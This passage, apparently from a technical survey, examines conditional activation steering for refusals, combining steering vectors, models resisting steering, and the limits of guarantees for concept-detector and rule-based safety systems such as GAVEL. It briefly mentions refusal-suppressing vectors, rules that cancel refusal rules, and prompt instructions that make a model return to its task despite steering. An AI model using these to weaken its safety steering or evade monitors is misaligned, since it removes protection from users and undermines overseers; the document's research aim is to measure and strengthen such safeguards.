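Conditional activation steering (CAST) needs a vector for only one behaviour. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced it because adding a refusal vector to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. They add a condition vector $c$, which represents a kind of prompt:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

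Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine between that part and the whole activation. The function $f$ is 1 if the cosine passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it serves as an atom. Once the condition is met, the program adds the refusal vector $v$ at every later step.

To find the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and compliant answers, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They computed the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of ordinary ones. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether the cosine had to be above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt counts as harmful if the cosine at layer 7 is below 0.048, even though the vector is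 called "harmful".

They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The results for three of them show how often each model refused before and after steering:

| Model | Harmful prompts: before / after | Harmless prompts: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% / 90.7% | 0.0% / 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% / 86.2% | 5.2% / 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 2.4% |

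Conditions can also form rules. "If hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" combines two thresholds with "or". Reversing a comparison gives "not", so an operator can restrict an assistant to health questions with the rule "if not health, then refuse". The connectives apply to truth values, so they obey propositional logic exactly, as they do in ActivationReasoning. Negation still has its usual problem, since the assistant will refuse any health question that the detector misses. Such restrictions worked better when the permitted category was less similar in meaning to the others. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

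Rules can conflict. For example, one may add the refusal vector while another subtracts it. If a prompt meets the conditions of both rules and their strengths are equal, the changes cancel and the model responds as if it had not been steered. Lee and colleagues found that rules which remove refusal can weaken rules which induce it. A rule engine could report the contradiction, but the steered activation shows no sign of it.

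*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses CAST as a baseline and, like the original code, checks CAST's condition only while the model processes the prompt. This version won't react if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. GAVEL, by contrast, checks every token the model writes.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The harmless prompts in the 2024 test were ordinary instructions, such as a question about countries that use the euro. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used harder cases. They collected 50 harmful prompts that each of four small models had answered. For each prompt, they then generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words.

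The table compares CAST with unconditional refusal steering and two newer methods, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength according to a harmfulness signal, and AlphaSteer learns constraints meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. The results are averages over the four models, and the last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change on MMLU |
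|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | none |
| Unconditional refusal vector | 90.3% | 51.6% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.4% | −1.3 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |

The condition helps, since CAST answers far more harmless prompts than unconditional steering does. But CAST still refuses about a fifth of them, compared with 2% to 6% of the ordinary prompts in the 2024 table. The studies used different models, so the harder prompts may not explain the whole gap.

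General benchmarks can miss this damage. With CAST, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.07 points on MMLU, but it answered 70.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 97.1%. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they seldom trigger the condition.

CAST changes the activation only when its condition is true, so these extra refusals must come from false detections. On Llama, they mostly affected prompts structured like harmful requests, and on Gemma, prompts that used the vocabulary of harmful requests. In both cases, the "harmful" atom partly tracked the form or wording of a prompt rather than the intent behind it.

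Some newer methods also drop the fixed vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes SADI, which builds a different steering vector for each input from that input's activations. This allows finer adjustment, but an auditor can no longer inspect one vector per rule.

### Resistance to steering

A model sometimes returns to its original task while steering continues. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), using 38 requests for explanations on topics from mathematics to housekeeping. They added the direction of an unrelated SAE feature to the activation at every token the model generated.

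In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about how to calculate probabilities while being steered towards body positions. It began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response at explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Of Llama-3.3-70B's 4,877 responses, 7.4% contained a restart and 3.8% ended with a better attempt than the first. In each of the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of responses improved this way.

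Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses, so the models don't normally correct themselves on these prompts.
- Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to random features with similar activity gave 4.2%, which is within the margin of error.
- An unsteered copy of the model, given the off-topic beginnings as if it had written them, restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. It also succeeded in about 95% of its corrections, compared with about half.

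The last control shows that the off-topic text alone can cause a restart, so the model doesn't have to detect that anyone has changed its activations. The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 corrected responses, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on a separate relevance scale. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length to continue, its continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The correction may also be a more helpful context than an ordinary passage, or other mechanisms in the model may contribute.

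The 3.8% figure doesn't apply directly to logical steering, because these features were unrelated to the question, whereas a correct conclusion fits it. McKenzie and colleagues leave steering on safety-relevant concepts to future work. They also count only explicit restarts, so the results exclude cases where a model returns to the topic without saying so. All five models date from 2024, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

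An instruction in the prompt can make restarts much more common. When instructed to get back on track if it went off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of responses. A user could include such an instruction too, so an operator who steers a model away from a scam still needs to check the output.

### Does adding two vectors mean "and"?

If a program concludes both A and B, the obvious way to steer is to add both vectors. Suppose the vectors have length one, both have strength $\alpha$, and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$. The activation then moves by

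$$\alpha\,(1 + \rho)$$

along each of the two directions. Perpendicular vectors have $\rho = 0$ and don't interfere. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured the cosines between vectors for conversational tones in a Llama model with three billion parameters. They found −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". The same $\alpha$ therefore gives the first pair 55% of the intended push and the second pair 146%.

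"Concise" and "expert" are logically compatible, but their vectors partly cancel. Raising both strengths by a factor of 1.8 restores the intended push, but it also makes the combined vector about 35% longer than it would be for perpendicular directions, which brings the model closer to incoherence.

Differences in vector length make this worse. Without scaling, some of the personality trait vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues examined were up to 2.8 times as long as others. If two vectors differed this much and had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the activation by $1 - 2.8 \times 0.45 = -0.26$ times the shorter vector's length along that vector's direction. Steering towards "A and B" would then push the model away from B, if B is the trait with the shorter vector.

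Adding vectors does work for some pairs. In four Llama and Qwen models, Kang and colleagues combined a vector for the output language with one for conciseness and, separately, with one that suppresses refusals. Both pairs worked when they added each vector at its own best layer, and combining all three partly worked. The successful pairs were close to perpendicular, and combinations became less reliable as the cosine between the vectors rose. They suggest that poor choices of layer and strength may explain earlier failures, such as the largely unsuccessful attempt by van der Weij and colleagues in 2024 to sum several safety-related vectors.

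However, their score doesn't directly test whether responses have both properties. They average each property over all responses, then take the harmonic mean of the averages. If 70% of responses are in the right language and 70% are concise, the harmonic mean is 70%, but the share that are both can be anything from 40% to 70%. A test of conjunction has to count the responses that have both properties.

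Ghasemi and colleagues use a stricter measure that is positive only if every attribute improves. Their method rotates the activation within a space that contains all the target directions, and only at tokens where the activation points away from at least one target. They report stronger and more balanced results on three models than with summed vectors. Improving every attribute is still a weaker condition than satisfying "and", because an answer can become slightly more concise and slightly more expert without being concise or expert.

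Another remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains them under this constraint and limits how many vectors act on each token. It relaxes the constraint somewhat, because attributes with similar meanings can benefit from overlap. A simpler method subtracts from B's vector the part that lies along A. This is Widdows's formula for "B NOT A", so the result may no longer represent B. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds that making vectors perpendicular reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy separated poorly, probably because some of the example texts expressed both.

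Adding vectors isn't equivalent to a logical "and", even when the vectors are perpendicular, because adding the same vector twice doubles its strength. On PrOntoQA, doubling the strength from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered accuracy from about 75% to 34%. A program that reached the same conclusion through two rules, and added the vector once for each, could therefore make a correct answer wrong.

The size of the change to the activation also depends on how many conclusions the program steers towards. In the PrOntoQA example, forward chaining derives 24 statements about Alex, including that he is wooden and shy. If their vectors were perpendicular, steering towards each at a strength of 0.4 would add a vector almost twice as long as the activation. The program therefore has to select which conclusions to act on, and the rules alone don't determine which.

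*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to change activations according to a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless", instead of adding vectors. It tests this network on instructions with five and ten constraints. The word "and" is part of the network's input, so there are no separate strengths to balance. But no explicit operation defines the conjunction, so whether it obeys logical laws can be checked only by experiment.

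## What can be guaranteed

Suppose an operator wants to promise that a system built on detected concepts will respond correctly, for example that it will stop every phishing email and leave charity newsletters alone. The promise depends on five premises:

1. The atoms are correct, so every detector reports its concept when the concept is present and only then.
2. The rules are true, and they cover the case.
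3. The inference is sound.
4. The intervention works, so the right conclusion leads to the right output.
5. Deployment resembles the tests.

Logic secures only the soundness of the inference. The other premises are claims about the world and need evidence. If the inference is sound, a wrong response requires a wrong atom, a wrong or missing rule, or a failed intervention. Therefore

$$P(\text{wrong response}) \le P(\text{atom error}) + P(\text{rule error}) + P(\text{intervention error})$$

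whether or not the errors are independent. With error rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the system responds wrongly at most 6% of the time. The resemblance between tests and deployment has no term of its own, because it is what entitles the operator to put test results into the formula at all.

### The inference

Forward chaining is sound. If the starting atoms and the rules are true, every conclusion in the first round follows from true conditions by a true rule, so it is also true. The second round then starts from true statements, and the same argument applies to it and every later round.

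The proof assumes that negated conditions are true whenever the program treats them as true. A program that treats undetected concepts as false therefore relies on its detectors missing nothing, which is an assumption about the atoms. The proof also doesn't apply to the vector and matrix operations that break Boolean laws. It covers the method rather than the code, although a rule engine of this kind is short enough to test thoroughly.

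### The rules and the Bay Bridge

Helff and colleagues illustrate the rule Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge with a sentence about a selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge in "SF, USA". If the selfie were on the Bay Bridge, all three atoms would still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

The obvious repair is to add the condition ¬Bay Bridge, but the rule still fails for San Francisco's smaller bridges, such as the drawbridge on Third Street, and for any text in which the detector misses the Bay Bridge. Requiring a mention of Marin County, where the Golden Gate Bridge ends, would make the rule more reliable by excluding most texts about the Bay Bridge, but it would also exclude the original selfie sentence.

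An empty list of rules contains no false rule and never leads to a false conclusion, but it also never stops a phishing email. So the premise has to be that the rules cover the relevant cases, as well as that they are true.

The evidence for a rule depends on what kind of rule it is. Golden Gate Bridge → Bridge is true by definition. The rules in PrOntoQA are true by stipulation, so the benchmark is a poor test of the premise that the rules are true. Terrorism → Unsafe expresses a policy, so it should be judged by whether the people responsible for the policy agree with it.

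The bridge rule is an empirical generalisation. To test it, a researcher could collect texts that people judge to meet all three conditions and count how many are about the Golden Gate Bridge. The result would depend on the source, since travel blogs would probably support the rule better than traffic reports from Oakland. To test coverage, the researcher needs cases collected independently of the rules, such as reports of real scams.

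If a language model proposed the rules, a program could check them against data and remove those that fail, as Helff and colleagues suggest. The bridge rule would pass this check if the data contained no other bridge in San Francisco.

### What a test of the atoms supports

Suppose a detector raises no false alarm in 500 harmless conversations. If its true false-alarm rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{500}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

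$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006$$

The test therefore cannot rule out a false alarm rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms in a million conversations. If a test of $n$ conversations produces no false alarms, the upper bound on the rate is roughly $3/n$. To support a claim of at most one false alarm in a million, the operator would need about three million conversations with no false alarms.

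The same calculation applies to a complete rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested each GAVEL rule on 500 harmless dialogues and report a false-alarm rate of 0.00 for seven of the nine rules. They round to two decimals, so 0.00 could mean up to two false alarms, which would raise the bound to about 1.25%.

There is less evidence about missed cases, since each category had only 100 misuse dialogues for testing. GAVEL detected all 100 romance scams, but its true miss rate could still be 3%.

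These bounds can also be too optimistic. If the 500 conversations consist of 50 groups of ten near-copies, the test provides little more information than 50 conversations would, and the bound rises to about 6%. This is a real risk when one language model writes all the test dialogues from similar instructions. A perfect score is also weak evidence if the researcher chose the threshold using the same conversations.

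Testing many rules weakens the confidence further. A 95% bound is wrong in up to 5% of tests, so the confidence that nine such bounds all hold may be only 55%. To be 95% confident in all nine, an operator has to accept a bound of about 1% for each rule instead of 0.6%.

### When the inputs change

A bound describes the population from which the test conversations came. If a tenth of the conversations in deployment are of a new kind, the test says nothing about that tenth. Even with a bound of 0.6% on the familiar conversations, the overall false-alarm rate could be as high as

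$$0.9 \times 0.6\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10.5\%$$

GAVEL had a false-alarm rate of 8.8% on UltraChat, or 44 false alarms in 500 conversations. A rate of 0.6% would give about three, although the UltraChat figure may combine several rules.

The bound can also stop holding in longer conversations, because false detections accumulate when the window covers the whole conversation. Rozenfeld and colleagues' test dialogues have only 7 to 18 exchanges.

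Detectors may also fail against inputs or models adapted to them, and a test on ordinary inputs can't rule this out.

To support the premise that deployment resembles the tests, an operator can draw a random sample of live conversations, have people label it, and repeat the calculation. The new bound applies only to the period the sample came from, so the operator has to keep sampling. A check that takes less work is to train a classifier to tell test conversations from live ones by their activations. If it succeeds, the two populations differ, but they may still differ in a way this classifier can't detect if it fails.

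### The intervention

Evidence that steering works has to come from the steered outputs, because a correct conclusion can still lead to a wrong answer if the steering strength is slightly off. It is easier to guarantee that a program will stop the model by withholding its output whenever a rule fires. This doesn't depend on how the model reacts, so ordinary software testing can support the claim that the program works.

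The remaining difficulty is that a rule may fire too late. GAVEL's detector processes tokens in groups of five, so a chatbot that displays each word as it is generated may show part of a forbidden sentence before the rule fires. The operator can hold back each reply until the check is complete, but a romance scam may not satisfy its rule until the fifteenth exchange, after the victim has read the first fourteen.

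### Rules satisfied by the wrong concepts

So far, a researcher has been able to test atoms and rules separately, but this is harder when a network learns its concepts from the outcomes of the rules.

Neuro-symbolic predictors often use a network to extract concepts from an input and a logic layer to derive a label from those concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The training data specify only whether the car should stop, so the network has to learn the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" without labels for them.

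Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the probability of stopping is

$$1 - (1-0.9)(1-0.2) = 0.92$$

A network that swaps the two concepts assigns 0.2 to the red light and 0.9 to the pedestrian. The result is again 0.92, so training doesn't favor the correct network. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. The system fits the training labels as well as any system can, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings.

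The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. In one example, an autonomous ambulance uses the same network with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance might ignore pedestrians in an emergency.

More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because the wrong concepts give the right label on every example. Marconato and colleagues count the possible solutions with the formula

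$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data} \Big\}$$

Here $g$ is the true combination of concepts, $\alpha$ maps true concepts to learned ones, and $\beta$ applies the rules to obtain a label. The sum counts the mappings that always lead to the right label, of which one is correct and the rest are shortcuts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the problem, has an example small enough to count the mappings by hand. A network is trained on images of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

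Marconato and colleagues analyse several remedies, and the digits show what they can do:

| Additional training information | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The sum 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
| The products 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| Both products and the sum 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 |
| A direct label for the image of 2 | 10 |
| Direct labels for the images of 2 and 4 | 1 |

The products leave four mappings because addition and multiplication don't depend on order, so the network can still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries and treats finding the shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem. A researcher can therefore search the rules for alternative meanings before training anything.

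Another remedy requires the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts, so different combinations of concepts must remain distinguishable. This rules out a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, but not one that consistently swaps the two, because a swap loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limitations of both reconstruction and concept labels. Labels fix only the concepts and examples they cover. For example, the single label for 2 settles the meaning of 2 and 3 but leaves 4 and 5 open.

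A system can also satisfy a rule without using it. For example, a network trained to satisfy Threat → Unsafe can do so by never reporting a threat. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes such trivial solutions from those that follow an unintended interpretation. The risk of a trivial solution is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal.

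None of this applies directly to ActivationReasoning's labelled concepts or GAVEL's cognitive elements. Both methods train their detectors on examples labelled for each concept, and a person writes the rules separately. The detectors can still respond to a word or style that happens to accompany the label, but the rules don't make this more likely.

The separation isn't complete in GAVEL. Rozenfeld and colleagues set the thresholds using 20 checked dialogues per element and held-out misuse dialogues. A threshold chosen partly to make the verdicts right could compensate for a poor detector elsewhere in the rule. This allows much less compensation than training a whole network on the verdicts, because each element has only one threshold to adjust.

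The full problem would return if someone trained detectors for Slur and Educational using only the labels "hate" and "not hate". High accuracy on those labels wouldn't show that either detector had learned its concept. The researcher would have to check each detector against labels for its own concept.

### What formal verification proves

A proof can cover infinitely many activations at once, not only those from tested examples. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use proofs to check statements such as "if the model predicts a truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears" in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. They write these statements in a small logical language, $\text{Con}_{\text{spec}}$, whose atoms compare the strengths of two concepts or state the predicted class.

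The model being verified is a version of ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. Its encoder turns an image into an activation $z$ with 512 entries, and a single linear layer turns $z$ into ten class scores. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, is used to measure concepts. It represents images and text in the same space, so captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" give a direction for each concept, and nobody has to label images for this step.

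ResNet-18 and CLIP have different activation spaces, so Mangal and colleagues fit a linear map with an offset, $r(z) = Mz + d$, which is meant to carry ResNet-18's activation for an image onto CLIP's activation for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine between $r(z)$ and the concept's direction $q$. When two strengths are compared, the length of $r(z)$ cancels, and "wheels are stronger than ears" becomes

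$$(Mz + d) \cdot \left( \frac{q_{\text{wheels}}}{\|q_{\text{wheels}}\|} - \frac{q_{\text{ears}}}{\|q_{\text{ears}}\|} \right) > 0$$

"Wheels are stronger than ears" and "the model predicts a truck" are both linear conditions on the activation $z$. A solver can therefore search a whole region for an activation that the model classifies as a truck but where ears are at least as strong as wheels. If there is none, wheels are stronger than ears for every activation in the region that the model classifies as a truck. Each search took at most a few seconds.

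A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Let $z = (a, b)$, with $a$ between 0 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts a truck when $a \ge b + 0.5$, and the strength of wheels exceeds that of ears by $1 + a - 2b$. Whenever the model predicts a truck, this difference is at least $1.5 - b$, which is at least 0.5 because $b \le 1$. Wheels are therefore stronger than ears for every truck in the region, although they are weaker at $a = 0$, $b = 1$, where the model predicts something else.

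Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a statement about images is equivalent to checking the same statement about the activations $z$ that the encoder produces for them. This holds because the predicted class and the concept strengths depend on the image only through $z$. The solver therefore never has to analyse the encoder, which is by far the largest part of the network.

### The map between the two models

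The proof is about wheels only if the map preserves the meaning of "wheels". A perfect link between the models would require $r(z)$ to equal CLIP's own activation for every image, which Mangal and colleagues call faithful alignment. This doesn't hold, since the map accounts for 79% of the variance in CLIP's activations on test images.

Two examples show the mismatch. In the first, ResNet-18 classifies a picture of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classifies it correctly. When CLIP's classifier receives ResNet-18's activation through the map, it also outputs "ship". In the second, ResNet-18 classifies a ship as a frog and CLIP classifies it correctly, but CLIP's classifier outputs "frog" when it receives the mapped activation.

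These errors are less damaging if the goal is to understand what ResNet-18's activation represents, because in both examples the map carries over ResNet-18's own mistake. But the proof then concerns a direction in ResNet-18's activations that CLIP associates with wheels, not whether the image contains wheels. Mangal and colleagues accept that their verification is sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts.

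To support the interpretation, they used human annotations to form 522 comparisons that should hold for particular classes, such as wheels scoring higher than wings for trucks, and measured how often these held on test images. When CLIP measured the concepts directly, most of the truck comparisons held consistently, except those involving text on the vehicle. For verification, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images. The evidence that the atoms are correct therefore comes from tests, which have the same limits as tests of any other detector.

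### How much the proofs cover

A proof also needs a region to cover, and nobody knows how to describe the set of all realistic images mathematically. Mangal and colleagues instead use boxes, taking the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 entries among the images that the model classifies as trucks. The resulting box contains those images, but also many combinations of values that perhaps no image produces. A statement can fail at one of these combinations without revealing a fault in the model.

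Smaller boxes had fewer violations. Violations decreased when the box included only correctly classified trucks, and decreased further when the researchers divided the trucks into 11 groups with similar patterns of active neurons and gave each group its own box. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only one activation, so a proof about either box establishes no more than a test on one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

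One practical advantage of the boxes is that a program can check whether the activation for a new image lies inside a verified box. If it does, the proved statement applies to that image, so for this property the operator doesn't have to assume that deployment resembles the tests. However, the boxes are so small that many images would probably fall outside them.

A proof can also succeed because the statement is vacuously true. Mangal and colleagues define "the image has concept A" to mean that A is stronger than every other concept on the list. Under that definition, an image can't have both metal and wheels, because each would have to be stronger than the other. One of their example statements about trucks begins with the condition "has metal and has wheels", so it would be true of every model. A user who applied the printed definition would get a valid proof that gives no information about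 how the model treats trucks. Mangal and colleagues avoid this in practice by comparing a concept only with irrelevant ones.

### Are conditional guarantees useful?

Stating the premises separately helps to locate a failure. If the system reports the Golden Gate Bridge in a text about the Bay Bridge, an auditor can check the three atoms, find them correct, and conclude that the rule is at fault and that retraining the detectors would not help. Separate premises also show what a change affects. After a model update, the operator has to retest the detectors and the steering, but the update does not affect whether the rules are true.

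An operator who only wants to know how often the system fails should test it as a whole rather than test each premise separately. If the operator tests atoms, rules and interventions on 500 cases each and finds no errors, the upper bounds on the three error rates add up to 1.8%, with a joint confidence of at least 85%. If the operator instead tests the complete system on 500 cases and finds no errors, the bound is 0.6% with 95% confidence.

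The case against conditional guarantees is that users tend to hear them as unconditional. Some neuro-symbolic predictors are guaranteed to produce outputs that follow from the detected concepts and the rules. For the self-driving car, this means that it stops whenever the network reports a pedestrian. A passenger will probably take it to mean that the car stops whenever there is a pedestrian, which is what matters for safety but isn't guaranteed, because the network can miss one.

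The field's vocabulary encourages this reading. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend GAVEL as an additional layer "where explicit guarantees matter most". GAVEL makes its rules explicit, but their experiments only give error rates for particular sets of dialogues. Helff and colleagues present their work as a path to "more reliable and auditable AI". An auditor can follow each deduction, but following it does not show whether the atoms it starts from are correct.

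The objection is mostly about how people state guarantees, and a precise statement can answer it. For GAVEL's phishing rule, the statement might read: "The rule raised at most two false alarms on 500 harmless dialogues about related subjects, each written by GPT-4.1 and 7 to 18 exchanges long. If these dialogues are independent samples, the false alarm rate for dialogues of this kind is below about 1.25%, with 95% confidence." A charity that uses the model to write newsletters can then see that nobody has measured the rate for its own texts.
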